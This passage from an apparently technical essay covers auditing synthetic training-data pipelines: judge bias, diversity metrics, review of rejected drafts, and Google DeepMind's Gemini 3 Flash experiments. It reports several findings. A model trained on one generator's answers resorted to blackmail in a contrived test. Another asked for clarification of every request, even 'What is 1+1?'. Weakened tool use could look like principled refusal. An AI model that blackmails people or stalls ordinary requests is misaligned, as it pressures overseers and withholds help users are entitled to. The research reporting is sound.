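A filter in the same project treated cues unequally. Claude 4 Sonnet checked whether each altered transcript kept its original meaning. It rejected 20.0% of the real transcripts with added religious phrases such as "God bless", but none of those in which only a name suggested a religion. Human reviewers rejected 2.4% and 0%, respectively. The two sets of rates are comparable only if Claude and the human reviewers saw the same transcripts. If people saw only the ones Claude had passed, their low rate would be weak evidence about Claude's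 mistakes.

A rewriting step has no acceptance rate, because it returns a version of every document. The equivalent measures are the share of dialect letters that are still in dialect after rewriting and the share of other letters that became dialect. Developers should measure both from the rewritten text, because a letter planned in dialect keeps that label in the records even if the rewriter has removed all the dialect.

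### Perplexity, defaults and spread

Perplexity under the generator shows whether a stage favours text that the generator can easily predict. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size and 7.04 on human answers. For the 70B version, the figures were 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44. A drop in the data's perplexity from 2.6 to 1.3 under the 8B model would therefore be a large move toward that model's own writing. However, the models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones, which probably accounts for some of the gap, since words are easier to predict with more context. Correcting misspellings also lowers perplexity, so interpreting a fall after rewriting requires checking what the rewriter changed.

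A more direct test compares the data with the generator's default output. Developers ask the generator for the same types of document, without the instructions about voice or values, and train a small classifier to distinguish the results from the original drafts. They then apply the classifier after every stage. If it labels 10% of the drafts as default but 35% of the finished documents, the data have moved toward the generator's defaults. Both groups of training examples should cover similar topics, or the classifier may learn to separate them by topic.

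For variety, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose a score based on how easily each text can be told from the rest. With K(i, j) as the similarity of texts i and j, text i contributes

exp(K(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(K(i, j)/τ),

and the score is the sum over all texts. In principle it runs from 1, when all n texts are identical, to n, when all are distinct. Suppose that 100 texts each have a similarity of 1 with themselves and 0.3 with every other text. If τ is 0.1, the score is about 92, and it falls to 36 if the similarity between texts rises to 0.6. But if τ is 1, the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5. The setting matters so much that only scores with the same τ, embedding model and sample size are comparable. The time needed to turn similarities into a score grows with n², compared with n³ for the Vendi score, an older measure based on eigenvalues,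 although the Vendi score has a faster version for simple similarity functions.

More varied data are not always better. In a case study in *SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data, researchers deliberately skewed a dataset, which lowered its diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Replacing keywords in the requests raised the score to 0.65, but validity fell because some of the new requests no longer made sense. If a sample of the target exists, the collision ratio of Skobelev and colleagues is more informative because it can detect both too much and too little variety.

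### Reading the rejects

None of these measures shows whether the discarded texts deserved it. For that, people have to read a random sample of rejects, ideally without knowing the judge's verdict. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, ran such a check on two filters in a pipeline that writes test questions about financial, legal and patent documents. GPT-5 Nano had judged the items, and eight researchers reviewed 480 of them using the same criteria:

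| Filter | Rejected items that people would have kept | Accepted items that people would have rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 51 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Questions | 59 of 120 | 12 of 120 |

Nearly half of the rejected items were acceptable. Cho and Lee consider this loss reasonable because flawed questions would spoil a test. The same loss may not be justified for a dataset whose value lies in its unusual documents.

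These figures do not directly give the share of good drafts that the filters lost, since half of the sample consisted of rejects by design. If a filter rejects a fraction R of all drafts, g is the acceptable share of the rejects and b is the faulty share of the accepted drafts, the loss is

R·g / [ R·g + (1 − R)(1 − b) ].

The combined figures in the table give g = 46% and b = 8%. A filter that rejected 30% of its input would then lose about 18% of the good drafts. Calculating this separately for dialect and default letters would show whether the judge makes more mistakes on one of them.

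A filter can wrongly reject answers written in a particular style. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that people had marked wrong, but it rejected 8.5% of those they had marked right. These wrongly rejected answers were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. Wrongful rejections can be rarer on tasks with checkable answers. In *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), checks on unfinished solutions to mathematics and chemistry problems wrongly stopped between 2.4% and 4.2% of the good ones. The paper counted a solution as good if it passed the pipeline's own final checks, so the test would not show mistakes in those checks.

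Agreement between two judge models, such as the 91% in *From Procedures to Permissions*, is a poor substitute for human readers. If 5% of the letters in a dataset are in dialect, two judges could disagree about every one of them and still agree on 95% of the dataset. Bashir and colleagues inferred from the number of items kept at each level that their reviewer mainly removed noise and redundancy, and reading the rejected items could confirm this.

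### Better audit scores, worse models

Measurements of the data may not predict how well a model trained on them performs. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of choosing 64 synthetic examples for classifying news topics or sentiment in four African languages. The method with the most accurate labels, 90.4% correct according to a judge, produced classifiers with an average F1 score of 0.163. Taking the first 64 examples gave 76.7% correct labels and an F1 of 0.167, while ranking by judged quality gave 89.0% correct labels and an F1 of 0.202. Within the eight combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between label quality and F1 averaged 0.04.

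The experiment was small, used one random seed, and left several classifiers barely able to do the task, so it is weak evidence about which selection method is best. But it suggests that developers should retrain a model on the data from before and after a suspect stage, at least on a small scale.

### Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind did some of this retraining in its 2026 study of Gemini 3 Flash, after its own synthetic data had taught the model an unwanted habit. The researchers wanted to give the model the traits in a short document. They used documents that describe a Gemini with those traits, such as Reddit threads and research papers, and chats in which an assistant shows them. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the chats as follows:

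1. The researchers split the traits document into parts, for example one trait each.
2. For each part, Pro invented a scenario in which the trait mattered and turned it into a user's message.
3. A critique step checked that the scenario was realistic and would bring out the trait. It helped to include an answer written without any instructions. If that answer was full of platitudes, the critic could change the user's message to force more engagement with the details.
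4. Pro answered the message with the trait in its system prompt.
5. In a separate conversation, Pro refined the answer to fit the trait more closely while keeping it realistic and unperformative.
6. A judge filtered out unrealistic or poor examples, and deduplication removed prompts with similar embeddings.

The researchers left the system prompts out of training. Training on the chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, by amounts the researchers call mild to significant, and training on the documents improved it on most of them. General capabilities hardly changed. The tests differed from the training data, for instance by requiring the model to use tools or withstand pressure over several turns. The researchers give no figures for what each stage removed or changed, so the study does not fill the gap described at the start of this section.

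In an early version of the data, the researchers tried to teach "appropriate agency" with examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even of questions like "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself, so a judge that reads one document at a time would have had no reason to reject it, but the data contained too many examples of the same kind. If every example has the form "if the request is vague, ask", a model can fit the data just as well by always asking.

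The researchers built a three-step check for such patterns:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of transcripts and lists patterns that recur within each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The pipeline merges similar patterns and drops any that appeared in only one scan.
3. **Autorate.** It turns each remaining pattern into a question for a judge, which counts matches across a larger sample. A strict count includes only unambiguous matches, and a broad one includes looser ones.

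A model scan would catch a habit spread over many topics, which deduplication misses. It can still overlook a pattern that the scanning model treats as normal. A high count also needs a baseline, which could come from the unprompted sample or real conversations.

For the retraining test, the researchers chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data. One was a direct opening that immediately agreed with or rejected the user's premise. The other was an opening that validated the user's emotions, which they suspected of making the model more likely to confirm a user's delusions. They removed the examples with one pattern at a time and retrained:

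| Training data | Direct openings | Emotionally validating openings |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic chats | 52% | 26% |
| Without the pattern in that column | 41% | 20% |

Removing the examples reduced both habits, but nearly four fifths of each remained. How often the model confirmed delusions did not clearly change. All three models trained on synthetic chats did about equally well on that test, and much better than a model trained without them. A safety test alone would therefore not have revealed the change in style. The researchers did not run a control that removed the same number of examples at random, so part of the drop could have another cause.

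Asking a model about its values is not enough for a retraining test, because the team also found that models trained on the documents learned to name the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. Some failures, such as giving in when a user pushes back, appear only over several turns. Training on synthetic chats alone also made the model worse at using tools, which in one test could look like a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped with both the tool use and the lack of variety.

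### Changing the generator

When bad examples are deleted rather than replaced, the remaining data and the model's existing habits determine how it behaves in similar cases. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* compares deletion with replacement. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro or from other models. The model trained on Pro's answers often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the answers came from other models.

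The next test covered the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Pro's answers to just those prompts removed the confusion about dates, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The result was similar for blackmail, using 540 prompts with role-play. These results are preliminary, and a third trait, expressing negative emotion, did not depend much on which model wrote the answers. Still, they suggest that replacing a generator's text works better than filtering it when the unwanted habit comes from the generator.

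Using several generators is a milder form of the same remedy. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on about 15,000 questions, with answers from people, from one Llama model, or from four different models. They then measured how surprising the fine-tuned models' answers were to the original Llama. Higher figures mean that the answers are further from its default:

| Source of the answers used for fine-tuning | 8B model | 70B model |
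|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on data from four generators moved the models in the right direction but closed only about 9% of the gap between data from one generator and data from people. These models also predicted human text better than models trained on a single generator, and their self-preference fell more. The drawback was that fine-tuning tended to weaken refusals whatever the data source, and models trained on synthetic answers could give more usable responses to harmful requests.

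Mixing generators takes a moderate amount of extra work, since each generator writes only part of the data, but the developers must test their prompts on all of them. Mixing also cannot remove a habit that all the generators share. Drafting with a base model changes the starting text more, but it produces more errors to fix.

### Quotas, judges and rejects

Quotas per attribute take little effort, and their effect on the mix is easy to predict. For each attribute, developers divide the number of documents they want by the acceptance rate to get the number of drafts to generate. For 300 dialect letters and 700 default ones, at pass rates of 60% and 90%, they need 500 and 778 drafts. Greco and colleagues recommend correcting a skewed mix this way, through the inputs to generation, instead of asking a model to be diverse. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related process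 for web data, which removes only obvious noise, ranks what is left, and then samples from the ranked groups to meet quotas.

A quota preserves variety only in labeled attributes. Within the group of letters written in dialect, for example, the judge can still choose the tamest ones. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since five attributes with four values each make 1,024. If the generator writes some combination badly, the quota will force weak drafts into the data.

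Replacing the judge with one from another model family takes little more than a change of settings. There is good evidence that this alters verdicts, but nobody has shown that it preserves unusual voices, and the new judge has its own biases. Before switching, developers can run both judges on the same few hundred drafts and compare acceptance ratios.

Changing what the judge looks for may do more. *NaiAD* (2026), a dataset of advertisements within chatbot answers, needed some examples that were good in one respect and poor in another, which models tend not to write. Its filter accepted a draft only if the scores matched the requested combination, so it discarded "smoothed" drafts that were too good. A similar filter would judge the ferry mechanic's letter on whether it sounds like the mechanic in the plan, rather than on how well it is written. However, the model in *NaiAD* scored its own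 drafts, and a judge that misreads dialect will also misjudge how well a letter matches a request for dialect.

A criterion can also reward variety directly. When *Privasis* (2026) refines a synthetic record, it calculates how the new version would change the variety of a sample of accepted records, as measured by the Vendi score. This could stop a rewriter from making every document alike, but errors also increase variety, so the criterion needs a separate validity check.

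Keeping a random share of rejects has not been tested directly, and it would probably do little to restore the mix. In the example with 1,000 letters, readmitting 20% of the rejects raises dialect's share only from 22.2% to 24.1%. It adds 38 letters, about 21 of which would be faulty at the rate Cho and Lee found. That small gain does not justify the added faults in data about values, where a few contradictory examples can do real damage. The random sample is more useful for human review, after which developers can restore the good letters and correct the criteria.

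### Limiting what the rewriter touches

Telling the rewriter to edit only the faulty passage should preserve more of a draft's voice, because the rewriter has fewer choices to make. It is also easy to check whether the rewriter complied by counting the words that changed outside the marked passage. Anthropic's rewriting prompt applies part of this idea by letting the model copy a good draft unchanged. But no experiment seems to have compared local edits with full rewrites on both voice and values.

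Google DeepMind's researchers instead recommend aggressive critique, ideally followed by rewriting from scratch, and would spend a limited budget on the strongest model for this stage. They think critiquing even a bad draft can lead to a better answer than the same model would write in one attempt. They did not run full ablations, and they judged how natural the text was and how well it showed the traits, not how much of the original voice survived. Local edits can fix a wrong sentence, but probably not an answer with poor reasoning throughout. Full rewriting therefore seems easier to justify for an AI assistant's answers than for the letters and stories of human characters.

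The easiest remedy is a list of patterns to avoid, such as Apollo Research's list of names and phrases. Google DeepMind added two plots to its list. In the "conversion arc", a frustrated character has an epiphany and realises that the AI system was right all along. "Propaganda" is generic corporate praise of the model with too little detail to support it. The researchers suspect that the conversion arc had muddled the training signal, and they expect other models to need different lists. Developers need to repeat the scan after every change to the list, because a ban can push a generator to its next default. A ban can also remove legitimate cases, since some people do change their minds.

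### Filters anchored to real data

All these remedies depend on someone's idea of good data. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, instead ask whether a synthetic example would help the model with real data. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. Their method, FROST, keeps a running average G of the gradients from real examples and scores each synthetic example with gradient g as

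u = G · g.

A positive score means a small training step on the synthetic example should also reduce the error on real data. FROST keeps a whole batch if its average score is moderate compared with recent batches. Otherwise, in its public tests, it drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and any examples with extremely high scores.

On a task that turns questions into database queries, a small Qwen model got 57.1% right after training on real data alone and 64.8% with all the synthetic data added. Dropping a random 20% of the synthetic data gave 64.1%, while using FROST to drop the same amount gave 65.7%. In a commercial advertising system, adding all the synthetic data made predictions slightly worse than using real data alone, while adding only the data FROST kept made them slightly better. A version of FROST that discarded whole batches removed 80% of the synthetic data for the query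 task and did worse than the full method. In an image experiment, training on the highest-scoring batches improved accuracy early on, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores.

Accuracy on database queries rose on average, but not in every category. Compared with using all the synthetic data, it rose from 39.2% to 42.8% on the hardest category but fell from 56.9% to 54.6% on the next hardest. Some voices could lose out in the same way. If the real examples contain little dialect, training on a letter written in dialect may do little to improve performance on the average real text, giving the letter a low score. FROST also needs real examples throughout training, which developers of synthetic documents about values often don't have. A small, carefully chosen set of real letters in the desired voices might work as the reference, but Wu and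 colleagues did not test anything like that.
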